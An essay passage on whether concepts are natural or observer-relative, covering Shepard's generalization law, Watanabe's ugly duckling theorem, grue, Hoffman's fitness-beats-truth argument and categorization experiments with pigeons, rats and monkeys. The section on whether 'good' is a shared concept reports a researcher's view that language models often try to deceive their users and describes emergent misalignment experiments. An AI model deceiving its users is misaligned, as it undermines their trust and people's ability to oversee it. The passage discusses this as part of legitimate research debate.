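Most of these experiments used a few simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on ordinary pictures, using 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They asked 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal was to have "enzyme X132" if another had it, and combined the answers with existing ratings of how similar the pictures were, for a total of 605,019 judgments. They concluded that the law holds for both the inferences and the similarity ratings. But the correlation between the two was 0.71 for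 animals and only 0.36 for vegetables, so people don't base every inference on how alike two things seem.

The law also applies to how people group objects. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, people made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the chance that they gave two objects the same name fell exponentially as the difference between the objects grew.

Shepard explained the curve by working out what the bird ought to believe. The poisonous butterflies occupy some region of its psychological space. The bird knows that the region contains the butterfly it ate, but not how wide the region is or where its edges lie, so it should average over the possibilities. Suppose that butterflies differ in only one respect. A region of width *m*, placed at random around the first butterfly, also contains a second one at distance *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*m*, or zero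 if *d* is greater than *m*. If widths of one, two and four steps are equally likely, the average probability at one step is

(0 + 1/2 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.42

and it falls to 0.17 at two steps and 0.08 at three. The narrow regions drop out first, so the curve is steep near the first butterfly and shallow further away. It is exactly exponential if the probability of each width is proportional to *m* exp(−*m*/*k*), and Shepard found that many other assumptions about the regions give roughly the same curve.

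Shepard called these regions natural kinds, and suggested that evolution had built their geometry into the minds of all sentient organisms. *Perceptual-Cognitive Universals as Reflections of the World* (1993) again describes kinds as connected regions in a space of possible objects that evolution has shaped. His explanation is therefore partly a version of the world-given view.

### The same law from limited capacity

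Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the law without natural kinds. He treats perception as a channel that can carry only so many bits from the senses to the mind. Some errors are unavoidable in such a channel, so the best it can do is make the costly ones rare. If *L* is the cost of mistaking one stimulus for another, and is the same in both directions, an optimal channel generalises between them as

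*G* = exp(*sL*)

where *s* is a negative number that depends on the channel's capacity. When the cost of a mistake is simply the psychological distance between the stimuli, this is Shepard's law. Sims applied the formula to nine published experiments, on stimuli that included tastes, vibrations on the skin, the stiffness of objects, loudness and musical timbre, and found that people's confusions followed the curve almost exactly.

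Unlike Shepard's, the new derivation predicts that reducing the information a person receives will flatten the curve by a calculable amount. Sims tested this on a classic experiment in which people identified spoken consonants through six levels of noise, and the slopes closely followed his predictions. The derivation also predicts that generalisation will be lopsided when some errors are penalised more heavily than others. In an experiment on loudness, listeners earned points for identifying tones correctly and lost points for mistakes. When they lost more points for overestimates than for underestimates, the penalties that Sims inferred from their mistakes also became lopsided.

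Sims had to infer how much each error matters to people from the same confusions he wanted to explain, which makes the close fit less impressive. His most convincing example, the JPEG program, avoids this problem. It shrinks photographs by discarding fine detail, and its code specifies which errors to avoid. Sims counted how often it replaced one shade of grey with another, and these substitutions also followed the exponential curve. JPEG did not evolve by natural selection, so the curve can evidently arise from compression alone.

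A third explanation needs even fewer assumptions. In *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, Frank (2018) argues that the curve follows from properties that any reasonable scale of perception must have. For example, moving a scale's zero point shouldn't change the pattern, and adding a constant to every distance in exp(−*d*/*k*) only multiplies the whole curve by a fixed number. Frank also notes that exceptions to the law often follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. Sims's formula gives that shape too if the penalty for a mistake grows with the square of the distance.

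Three different arguments lead to the same curve, so the curve alone isn't evidence for one over the others. Sims's results on noise and payoffs are stronger evidence for the shared-pressure view, because they show that generalisation changes with capacity and the penalty for errors, as that view would predict.

The law supports less convergence than the word "universal" suggests. It describes how generalisation falls off with distance in a creature's psychological space, but each creature has its own space. A pigeon and a person can both follow the law exactly while grouping colours differently, so following the same law doesn't guarantee that they share any concepts.

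### Where the two views part

Kulveit accepts that minds converge, partly because of natural latents. But he denies that convergence alone shows that an abstraction is a feature of the world, because similar learners might converge on something that only learners like them would use. He thinks this weaker claim explains most of the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis and for Huh and colleagues' argument that neural networks are converging on one model of reality.

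The two views predict different results when the world stays the same and the learner changes. If the world supplies a concept, a learner with a different design or goal should still find it, and learners should still agree on it under heavy use. Kulveit thinks a different design, a different goal or heavy use could end the agreement. He cites image classifiers that agree with people on ordinary photographs but not on slightly altered ones, and that agree better when designed to be consistent across image sizes.

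The shared-pressure view could explain any result. Its supporters can attribute any agreement between two learners to similar pressures, and any disagreement to something that differed. The view is testable only if someone names the relevant pressures in advance, as Kulveit begins to do with four levels.

Several readers of his post doubted that the views are distinct. One replied that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, since every learner needs to predict well and to save time and memory. If agents need to share only these pressures to converge, the views almost coincide, because all learners are under them and the world alone determines what they converge on. The reader conceded that if agents had to share more than this, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting.

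Sims's loudness experiment suggests that the consequences of each mistake also matter. The tones were the same in both conditions, but the listeners' errors changed with the payoffs. Still, confusing neighbouring tones differently is much less than forming a new concept of loudness. Wentworth and Lorell's point that a mind can't foresee what it will need to predict also applies here, though it is more convincing for a general-purpose learner than for an animal whose needs hardly vary.

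The readers also disagreed about similarity. Things that cluster under one description may scatter under another, as colours do when a programmer switches between two standard ways of coding them. One reader therefore argued that natural concepts require a naturally correct measure of similarity, whereas Kulveit's hypothesis requires only that learners measure it in similar ways. A second reader replied with a plot of dots from two sources. He had warped it until no clusters remained, but it still contained the information about which source each dot came from. The example shows that a concept can survive a change of description that keeps the relevant information. It doesn't show that a learner would find the concept, and the second reader admitted that this one was too hard for people to see. The example also doesn't apply when a creature's senses never pick up the information.

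### Whether "good" is a shared concept

Kulveit's hard case is the concept of *good*. Some people who have talked at length with Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, believe that it learned a general and perhaps natural version of this concept. If they are right, people could more safely hand important decisions to such systems, and refusing to might even be risky, since people could train a model's sound values away in favour of narrower ones. If the concept is only convergent, the model and its users may agree in nearly every ordinary case but disagree once the model pursues its version of *good* hard enough. Kulveit says he doesn't know which is true.

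One of his readers argued that human morality is an adaptation to life as an intelligent primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, people in different cultures would share the concept *good*, but intelligent aliens that lived like ants might not. Another reader replied that this confuses instincts with concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless, yet they have concepts of both. The difference between instincts and concepts matters for language models, which have no primate ancestors but must predict what people write. The reader who called the main pressures nearly universal guessed that *good* is not a natural abstraction in general, but allowed that it might be one for a mind trying to predict people.

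The AI safety researchers Gabriel Alfour and davidad debated the question in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026). Davidad thinks that leading models changed suddenly somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and now grasp what it means to be good instead of merely mirroring human values. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them into something more coherent. He accepts that the models often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam.

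Alfour replies that nobody has found such a concept in people or machines. People's moral judgments work fairly well in situations close to everyday life and fail badly outside them, and models contradict themselves depending on how a question is worded. He also thinks a model can learn people's understanding of good more easily than it can learn what is good. This last point seems to me the most important for judging the evidence, because a model trained on human writing would match human judgments in familiar cases whichever of the two it had learned.

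Davidad draws a comparison with mathematics, where aliens would presumably have the same concept of an integral as people and most of the same tricks for calculating one. Alfour answers that if morality were like that, there would be a standard definition of morals and whole classes of moral problems with agreed solutions. Davidad points out that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined the integral, and suggests that rights to life and property may be early solutions of that sort. Alfour thinks those rights have too many exceptions to count as solutions.

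Davidad also cites experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. He takes this as a sign that models can generalise good behaviour just as broadly. The experiments suggest that a model connects different kinds of bad conduct, but it could have learned the connection from human writing, so they don't favour either view.

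The two also disagree about what counts as evidence. Davidad says conversations with language models over the previous year restored his confidence in a natural concept of good. Alfour objects that people who spend that long with any source start to think like it, and that models amplify parts of their users' personalities. If so, a user's and a model's moral views are no longer independent, so agreement between them is poor evidence of convergence. Davidad himself wants some people to remain uninfluenced by language models so that they can judge the models' idea of good independently.

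## The view that concepts depend on the observer

Kulveit thinks that minds converge when they face similar pressures. Supporters of the observer-relative view go further and hold that any grouping is natural only to observers with certain senses, bodies and tasks.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave the view its best-known example in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934). He used the German word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. A tick, which is blind and by his account deaf, waits on a twig. When it smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of mammals, it lets go. If it lands on something warm, it crawls until it touches bare skin, then bores in and drinks. If it lands on something cold, it has missed and must climb again. Uexküll reported that a tick will drink any liquid of the right temperature through a membrane,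 so the taste of blood plays no part. The tick identifies a mammal only by smell, warmth and texture. It doesn't distinguish a fox from a farmer, and the flowers beside its twig are not part of its *Umwelt*.

The tick's category depends on the world as well as on the tick's senses. The three signals work only because that smell, that warmth and bare skin usually occur together in mammals, which makes them a cluster of the kind Boyd described. A tick and a zoologist would pick out many of the same animals, though only the zoologist would expect them to have milk and a backbone. Showing that *no* grouping is natural apart from an observer requires an argument that covers every possible grouping.

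### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe made an argument for this view in the 1960s. Bartlett (2015), in *The Species Problem and Its Logic*, notes that the first published proof, in French, compared crows with sparrows. Hans Christian Andersen's duckling appeared only in the English abstract.

Watanabe's theorem concerns the idea that things are alike to the extent that they share properties. Quine (1969) considered defining similarity this way and saw that one would first have to decide what counts as a property. The theorem covers the case in which everything counts as one.

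Take two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. Let any group of these animals count as a property, which an animal has if it belongs to the group. Each animal can be in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, including the empty one. Every pair of animals belongs together in exactly two of them:

| Pair | Groups that contain both |
|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B} and {A, B, D} |
| A and D | {A, D} and {A, B, D} |
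| B and D | {B, D} and {A, B, D} |

The same reasoning works for any number of objects *n*. Any two of them appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² groups, because a group that contains both may or may not contain each of the other *n* − 2 objects. The number of groups that contain the first object but not the second is also 2ⁿ⁻², so every pair differs in as many ways as every other pair. By this count, a swan resembles a duckling as much as it resembles another swan.

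Watanabe argued that logic doesn't determine how much weight each property should get. Most people would call {A, B} a real property (being a swan) and {A, D} an arbitrary list, and he held that in doing so they are giving some properties more weight than others.

Restricting the count to a few simple features doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the swans are white, the duckling is grey, and only swan A hatched on a weekday. Let "match" be a third feature, which an animal has if it is white and hatched on a weekday, or if neither is true.

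| | White? | Weekday? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan A | yes | yes | yes |
| Swan B | yes | no | no |
| Duckling D | no | no | yes |

An observer who records colour and day finds that swan A differs from the other swan in one respect and from the duckling in two. An observer who records match and day finds that swan A differs from the other swan in two respects and from the duckling in one. Both observers have the same information, because anyone who knows an animal's match and day can work out its colour. "Match" seems contrived to people who start with colour, but "white" seems just as contrived to someone who starts with match, because they have to define a white animal as one for which the answers for match and day agree.

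Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, thinks the mistake behind results like this is to count all shared properties equally. Philosophers often attribute such results to infinity instead. Bartlett points out that a swan and a duckling are both less than a thousand years old and both unable to speak English, and that such a list could go on forever. Blumson replies that the argument works just as well for a finite number of things, so clearer thinking about infinity won't solve the problem.

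Bartlett goes further and argues that logic rules out a single correct definition of *species*. Biologists have proposed more than twenty in three decades. The theorem doesn't prove his conclusion, because it shows only that counting properties can't reveal which groups are natural. The weights given to properties could still come from the world rather than the observer. Biologists also disagree with one another for more specific reasons. Some define a species by which animals can interbreed and others by common ancestry, and these tests can put the boundary in different places.

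### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem with prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is *grue* if people first examine it before some date, such as the start of 2030, and it is green, or if they don't examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two predict different colours for an emerald dug up in 2031.

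Goodman defined *bleen* the other way round from *grue*, as blue before 2030 and green afterwards, to answer the objection that *grue* has a date in its definition and *green* doesn't. A person who grew up with *grue* and *bleen* would define *green* as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", and would object that *green* is the word with a date in its definition. This is the same manoeuvre as with "match" and "white". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as one kind of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both.

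Goodman's solution was that people should prefer *green* because they have used it in many past predictions, which has made it better entrenched in their language. This would make natural concepts depend on how a community has used its language. It can't be the whole explanation, because pigeons, which have no language, also extend what they learn about one colour to similar colours on later days.

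### Where the weights could come from

David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, whoever is observing them. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he accepted that any two things share infinitely many properties, but held that a few properties are perfectly natural, such as the mass and charge of particles. Things resemble each other when they share these. Other properties are more natural the simpler their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones, so *green* should be more natural than *grue*. On this account, people who start with *grue* have chosen the wrong basic concept, even if nothing in their language reveals it.

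Lewis's reply blocks the step from the theorem to the claim that all groupings are equal, but it helps less with everyday concepts. A definition of *dog* in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long, and nobody has shown that it would be shorter than the definition of an odd grouping such as dogs plus half the foxes. Lewis also gives no reason to expect a pigeon's categories to follow the natural properties. That would require the further assumption that creatures do better when their categories follow those properties.

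Accepting too few properties also causes problems. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed combinations such as *red and square*, but no negative properties such as *not red* and no disjunctive ones such as *red or square*. Blumson argues that Armstrong's account implies that each thing has at most one property, in which case no two different things resemble each other. Blumson proposes keeping all the properties and weighting them by "naturalness or importance". But a property's naturalness and its importance may differ, because importance changes with the task. The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner observed in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that someone who gives enough weight to stripes will find a zebra more like a barber's pole than like a horse.

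Another reply avoids weighting properties. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another, and it doesn't depend on how we label either of them. A Fahrenheit thermometer gives the same amount of information about tomorrow's weather as a Celsius one. Natural latents depend only on quantities like this, so Wentworth and Lorell don't need to start with a list of preferred features.

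This works as long as one relabels each part separately. For example, if two lamps are both on half the time and both off the rest, seeing one reveals the other's state, so they share one bit of information. The same lamps can also be described by whether the first is on and whether the two match. These two answers still describe both lamps completely, but they share no information, because the second is always yes. The earlier problem returns because "match" mixes two parts that the first description kept separate, just as *grue* mixes a thing's colour with the date on which someone examines it.

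Wentworth answers that physics separates the parts. Things mostly affect their neighbours, so an animal's senses won't normally receive a scrambled mixture of five distant places. This is a good answer to *grue*, because a detector for grue things needs a clock as well as the filter and light sensor needed to detect green things, whatever language its maker speaks. It is less convincing when both descriptions are sensible. One of his critics pointed out that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes all of them together. Locality therefore rules out many strange concepts but doesn't determine a single set of good ones.

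### Useful perception and true perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has tried to show that natural selection favours concepts that suit the observer over concepts that match the world. In *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman simulated creatures competing for territory. Some perceived the amount of a resource accurately, while others perceived only a few categories that were useful for choosing territory. The accurate creatures often died out. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the computer by hiding how it works.

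Natural selection can favor less accurate perception, as a small example shows. A creature must choose between two pools, each equally likely to have any of four levels of salt. Levels 2 and 3 are worth 6 points to it, and levels 1 and 4 are worth nothing. Its senses can distinguish only two kinds of pool. If it distinguishes less salty pools (1 and 2) from saltier ones (3 and 4), both kinds are worth 3 points on average, so it averages 3 whichever it chooses. If it distinguishes middling pools (2 and 3) from extreme ones (1 and 4), it gets 6 points unless both pools are extreme, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 4.5. A creature with the second kind of perception will outbreed one with the first, even though it can't tell the saltiest water from the freshest.

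Hoffman's critics object that such results depend on the choice of payoffs. If the four levels were worth 0, 2, 4 and 6 points, the saltier pools would also be the better ones, and a creature that perceived the true order would already have the most useful categories. This objection bears on the more general theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021), which compares a creature that acts on the most likely state of the world with one that acts on expected payoff. Across all possible payoffs, the chance that the second does better is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of different perceptions a creature can have. With 101 perceptions, the chance is at least 98%.

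But most of these possible payoffs rise and fall without any pattern, which real payoffs seldom do. Treating them all as equally likely is like treating every group of animals as a property. Hoffman can fairly reply that many real payoffs rise and then fall, since too much salt, heat or water can be as deadly as too little.

The stronger criticism is that animals use the same senses for many purposes. Suppose the creature looks for drinking water a third of the time, with payoffs as in the first example. Another third of the time it needs salty water, and levels 3 and 4 are worth 6 points. The rest of the time it needs fresh water, and levels 1 and 2 are worth 6. Perceiving the true order now earns an average of (3 + 4.5 + 4.5)/3 = 4 points, while perceiving only whether a pool is middling or extreme earns (4.5 + 3 + 3)/3 = 3.5. In the evolutionary simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that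 Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022), a perceptual system also evolved to be more accurate when it had to serve many changing goals. Hoffman's argument is therefore strong for an animal like the tick, which uses its senses for a few fixed purposes, and much weaker for a person.

### What would count against natural abstractions

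*Grue* and the theorem concern what is logically possible. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post about Wentworth's hypothesis, makes the more practical claim that when minds converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds themselves are alike. In one of its examples, two learners watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, and only the first forms the concept *blue*. In another, a tarantula is shown lectures on Bulgarian history but can't grasp *Bulgaria* because it doesn't have the brain for it.

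The post isolates the effect of goals with a game on a six-by-six board whose squares start out black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around the board and can change the colour of the square beneath it. Player A earns a point for every black square in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, A could learn a separate rule for each square, but if it had to keep its program short, it would probably group the squares into halves. Player B sees the same board and has the same limits, but earns points for white squares around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four block, so B would group them into rim and centre. Knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim, because each half contains ten rim squares and eight central ones.

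The game is convincing evidence that goals alone can change concepts. But it is a poor test of the world-given view, because the colours of the squares are random. The colours in one part of the board carry no information about those in any other part, so they contain no natural latent for the players to find. A better test would use a patterned board and hide some of it, so that both players had to predict the hidden part.

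One commenter suggested putting both players on the same board, where A would have to learn *rim* and *centre* to predict what B will do. The post's honeybee example already addresses this sort of case. People learned what a honeybee's dance means to other bees only through years of deliberate study, and minds that have to study each other's concepts haven't converged on them naturally.

The author also asked what would count as evidence against the hypothesis, since its supporters didn't seem troubled by examples of minds that fail to converge. A defender replied that minds need to share an environment, but not senses, goals or limits. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, yet they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. The defender said that if minds that differed in these ways didn't converge, that would count against the hypothesis, provided that their goals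 rewarded general-purpose abilities and they actually had those abilities. Such minds could do without natural abstractions, but only by using enormous resources, for example to simulate the world particle by particle.

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) questioned Wentworth on the same issue. Soto suggested that pressure seems natural to creatures that care about large-scale patterns, but might not to one that cared only about a single particle's position. Wentworth answered that even this creature could do no better than track variables like pressure, because of chaos. Soto replied that this depends on what the creature can observe, and that one with different senses might have different natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed, but he expects a capable mind to overcome the limits of its senses, as people did by building thermal cameras, and to pick up new abstractions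 when it needs them.

With Wentworth's concession, the world-given view is that capable minds end up with the same concepts, though the concepts they start with may depend on the observer. Even then, the view may hold for some concepts and not for others. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI but doubts that it would have a concept like *easy to understand*, because easiness isn't in the environment.

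The condition about general-purpose abilities also makes the claim hard to test, because if two minds don't converge, a defender can always say that one of them wasn't capable enough. The claim is testable only if someone measures ability without looking at which concepts a mind has. The defender in the exchange made another prediction that also applies to less capable minds. Natural abstractions should form a discrete set, with gaps between them, and a weaker mind should use only some of the set. A pigeon would then lack many human concepts, but its natural concepts would match human ones rather than fall between them.

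## Whether distant species sort objects alike

The ancestors of pigeons and people diverged about 310 million years ago. According to *Picture-object recognition in pigeons*, by Delius, Emmerton and colleagues, early mammals became nocturnal and came to depend on smell, while birds stayed active by day and kept improving a visual system centred on the midbrain. The forebrain system that people use for vision expanded only after some mammals became active by day again. Delius and colleagues therefore think that pigeon and human vision are alike less because of common ancestry than because both animals now live by day. This makes pigeons useful for testing Quine's idea of an inborn sense of similarity, since theirs evolved largely independently of ours.

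All three views allow that a pigeon could learn to peck at photographs of people, but they differ on how it would do so and where it would go wrong. On the world-given view, any natural concepts a pigeon has should match ours, so pigeons and people should be unsure about the same cases. On the shared-pressure view, the two should agree about things both have to deal with, such as nearby solid objects in daylight, and disagree where their needs or processing power differ. On the observer-relative view, a pigeon will use whatever cue its eyes and brain pick up most easily, and it will stop agreeing with people once an experimenter separates that cue from the category.

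### Photographs, paintings and tissue slides

In *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*, Herrnstein describes the experiment he ran with Loveland in 1964. They projected slides onto a screen in the pigeon's chamber for about a minute each, around 40 with people and 40 without, in random order. If a slide showed a person or any part of one, pecking a key produced food, but only now and then, so that the bird couldn't treat the food's arrival as the sign that a person was present. If a slide showed nobody, pecking produced no food and kept the slide on the screen until the bird had stopped for some seconds. The experimenters took some of the slides themselves and borrowed or bought the rest, which came from all over the world.

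Delius and colleagues report that after about 700 trials the birds pecked more at slides with people, and that they immediately did the same with 80 slides they had never seen. Herrnstein reports that within a few weeks the birds were about as accurate as the experimenters. Their mistakes mostly made sense. They missed people who were far away, partly hidden or hard to make out against the background. They sometimes pecked at goats or distant telephone poles, which might be mistaken for people, and at cars and bicycles, which are often found near people.

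Herrnstein took these errors as a sign that the pigeons were sorting much as a person would. The cars and bicycles could also mean that the birds were relying on things that tend to surround people. Delius and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Greene in which pigeons that could sort such pictures relied mostly on something in the background. Edwards and Honig removed this cue in 1987 by showing the same backgrounds with and without a person, and their pigeons then learned to use the person. So pigeons can pick out people in photographs, but they don't need to when the background predicts food equally well.

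In 1976, Herrnstein and colleagues trained separate groups of pigeons to recognize trees, bodies of water or one particular woman in slides. On new slides, the birds averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The slides without trees included celery and a vine climbing a cement wall, and many of those without water showed something shiny, smooth or blue, so no single obvious cue would have been enough. Birds in the same group tended to find the same slides hard, especially among slides without the object, which suggests that they had similar ideas of what looks like a tree but isn't one. The experiments didn't test whether people would have found the same slides hard.

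Pigeons can also learn several categories at once. Pusch and colleagues recount a four-key experiment by Bhatt and colleagues in which pigeons learned to sort pictures of cats, flowers, cars and chairs, mastering all four categories at about the same speed. Pigeons have no evolutionary history with chairs, so an inborn template for each category can't explain why these were easy to learn. Repeating the pictures helped the birds but wasn't necessary. Lazareva and colleagues then trained pigeons to sort pictures into cars, chairs, flowers and people on some trials, and into natural and artificial things on others. The birds learned to do both, though they learned the narrower categories faster. They also learned *natural* rather quickly, perhaps because the flowers and people looked more like each other than the cars and chairs did.

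Some human categories depend on style instead of subject. The psychologist Shigeru Watanabe and two colleagues (1995) trained pigeons to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. The birds correctly sorted new paintings by the two artists and extended the distinction to other impressionists and cubists. Turning the Monets upside down disrupted their sorting, but turning the cubist paintings upside down did not. The birds seem to have used different cues for the two styles, rather than a single one such as the softness of the edges.

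A harder test is a category that neither pigeons nor people evolved to recognise. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, showed pigeons slides of breast tissue and rewarded them for pecking one coloured button for benign samples and another for malignant ones. The birds rose from 50% correct, which is chance, to 85% in 15 days. Levenson and colleagues then mixed in new slides and rewarded either answer to them, so that the test itself could teach the birds nothing. They ran similar tests with two kinds of mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In one, the birds had to detect tiny calcium deposits that can signal cancer, and in the other they had to say whether a mass was malignant. On the first day of testing, their average accuracy was as follows:

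| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | 87% | 85% |
| Calcium deposits | 83% | 69% |
| Masses | 71% | 50% |

The pigeons needed 80 days of training to reach this level on the masses, and on later days they scored 44% on the new ones. Levenson and colleagues concluded that the birds had simply memorised the training images. Radiologists find this task difficult too. On the tissue slides, the benign sample the birds found hardest had densely packed cells that looked like a tumour at low magnification, and one of the difficult malignant samples had few cells and duct-like structures like those in healthy tissue. These errors fit the world-given view's prediction that distant species should hesitate over the same borderline cases. They don't show that the pigeons used only the features a pathologist would use. When the researchers removed colour differences and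 evened out the brightness, other pigeons still learned the slides but did noticeably worse on new ones.

Levenson and colleagues also pooled the judgments of four birds trained on the single-colour slides. On a scale equivalent to the one Herrnstein and colleagues used, the individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85, and the group scored 0.99. Pooling helps only when the birds make different mistakes, so the four pigeons were not sorting in exactly the same way. They had trained on all the slides by then, so the 0.99 does not show how well the group would sort new ones. Delius and colleagues mention a similar finding by Fersen and Lea, who built a category of photographs of buildings from five features, including the type of building, the distance and the weather. Only a few of their pigeons learned to combine all five, and several attended to just some.

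### Groups made at random

The failure on the masses shows that a pigeon can learn the right answer for each picture in a set without finding anything the pictures have in common. Pigeons can also learn randomly assigned groups, but much more slowly than real categories, both in the four-key experiment and in others that Pusch and colleagues report.

Peissig and colleagues showed pigeons solid geometric shapes from different angles. The birds immediately treated different views of one shape as alike, but they never learned random groups that mixed views of different shapes. Pusch and colleagues suggest that the random groups cut across natural boundaries that the birds could plainly see.

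The pigeons must therefore have seen the views of each shape as similar before the experimenters taught them any groups. This counts against the idea that people impose their categories on the birds entirely through food rewards, but it doesn't show how much a pigeon has to know about an object to group its views together.

### Learning without a concept

The psychologists Fabian Soto and Edward Wasserman propose that it needs to know very little. Their *common elements model* explains how a pigeon could sort photographs using nothing but visual features and rewards. As Pusch and colleagues describe it, the model works roughly as follows:

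1. A picture passes through a layered network. Units in some layers detect features, and units in the layers between them pool detectors for the same feature at slightly different positions and sizes. Later layers respond to more complex features.
2. The features, or elements, that a picture activates include some that most members of its category share and others that are peculiar to that picture.
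3. Each active element adds to the model's prediction that a given response will bring food.
4. After the response, the model compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the strength of the active elements in proportion to the error.

A small example shows why this produces categories. Suppose that every photograph of a cat activates one element that all cats share and one of its own. All strengths start at zero, food counts as 1, and each active element changes by a fifth of the error. The first cat brings food that the model did not predict, so the error is 1 and both elements gain 0.2. The second cat activates the shared element again, which already predicts 0.2, so the error is 0.8 and its two elements gain 0.16 each. After ten different cats, the shared element has a strength of

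1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

and the tenth cat's own element has a strength of only about 0.03. An eleventh cat that the model has never processed will produce a prediction of 0.89. The model passes a transfer test because the shared element has taken up most of the learning.

The experimenter could also assign the cats at random, so that pecking at half of them brings food and pecking at the other half doesn't. Each unrewarded cat then undoes some of what the shared element gained from the rewarded ones. Because the shared element is equally active in both halves, it can't be used to distinguish them. The model has to learn from the elements unique to each photograph, which is slow because nothing it learns about one helps with the next. The same reasoning may explain the results with rotated shapes. If two views of a solid share nearly all their elements, few are left to distinguish them when they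 belong to different groups.

The model would also explain why pigeons pecked at cars and bicycles. An element from a car gains strength if cars appear more often in rewarded slides. In Edwards and Honig's paired pictures, the background was the same whether or not food was available, so its elements did not predict food and the birds had to rely on the person.

This process doesn't require the bird to know what a person or a cat is. In the terms used here, the model has categories but no concepts. Sorting new photographs correctly, even thousands of them, is therefore not evidence that a pigeon has a concept. Pigeons may still have concepts, since they may do other things with the same pictures.

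Soto and Wasserman compared the model with pigeons and people when they changed an object's size, showed it from an angle between two familiar ones or removed its surface detail. The model matched most of the pigeons' results, and in several experiments it was closer to the pigeons than to the people. People can recognise an object through larger changes of size, position and viewpoint than pigeons can. Pusch and colleagues infer that people have additional processing that pigeons lack, such as the ability to rotate an object in the mind. A pigeon and a person may therefore agree about a chair in an ordinary photograph but disagree when the chair is upside down or very small. Such a difference is easier to explain by the observer's processing power or make-up than by the structure of the world, which is the same for both.

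### The same pictures for rats, monkeys and people

Most experiments with pigeons measure how often the birds agree with labels that people have chosen. A more direct comparison is to give two species the same pictures and check whether they find the same ones hard. Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 rats and 45 people in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*. They invented two objects, one with a concave body and three balls in a level row, and the other with a convex body and the balls on a slant. The rats learned to touch the first for a sugar pellet. After further training with small changes, they took nine tests that showed the objects with new rotations, sizes, positions and lighting. The people did an online version.

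Rats and people passed every test, but people averaged 94% correct and rats 62%. Across the 287 pairs of pictures in the tests, the correlation between the rats' accuracy and the people's was only 0.18. Neither set of scores was perfectly repeatable, so even two species using the same method would have reached a correlation of only about 0.60. The rats tended to do better on some pairs because of differences in brightness, which had a correlation of 0.39 with their accuracy and −0.12 with people's. Brightness can't be the whole explanation, since the rats stayed above chance in training even on pairs where it gave no help or pointed to the wrong object.

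Schnell and colleagues used the image classifier AlexNet to investigate what else differed. Its early layers respond to simple patterns of light and dark, and its later layers to more complex combinations. The researchers chose some pairs that the early layers could separate better than the late ones, and others that the late layers could separate better. Rats scored 65% on the pairs that suited the early layers and 56% on those that suited the late ones. People did better on the second kind. Both species had learned to pick the same object, but the rats seem to have relied on simpler features.

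This is strong evidence that transfer to new pictures doesn't require a shared method. It also shows that kinship is a poor guide to which species sort alike, since rats are much closer relatives of people than pigeons are. But it is weaker evidence about natural concepts, because a lump with three balls on it doesn't occur in nature. A supporter of the world-given view therefore has no reason to expect rats and people to agree about it.

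*Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* (Altschul, Jensen and Terrace, 2017) compared seven monkeys with 41 people on more familiar things. Each trial showed four pictures, of a bird, a cat, a flower and a person, which the subject had to touch in a fixed order. The pictures changed on every trial, and random touching would succeed less than 5% of the time. After thousands of training trials, three monkeys got the whole sequence right on about half of trials. The people got no explanation of the task, but within 60 trials most made almost no mistakes.

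The results were different when the pictures were small details from paintings by Dalí, Gérôme, Monet and van Gogh. Each detail covered only 1% or 2% of the canvas, too little to show what the painting depicted. Four other monkeys completed about one trial in three. After 200 trials, people made each of the first three choices correctly about 70% of the time, which also gives about one complete sequence in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34, since the last choice is hardly ever wrong). With photographs, people paused before the first touch and then quickly made the other three, as though they had planned the whole sequence, but with the paintings they also paused before later choices.

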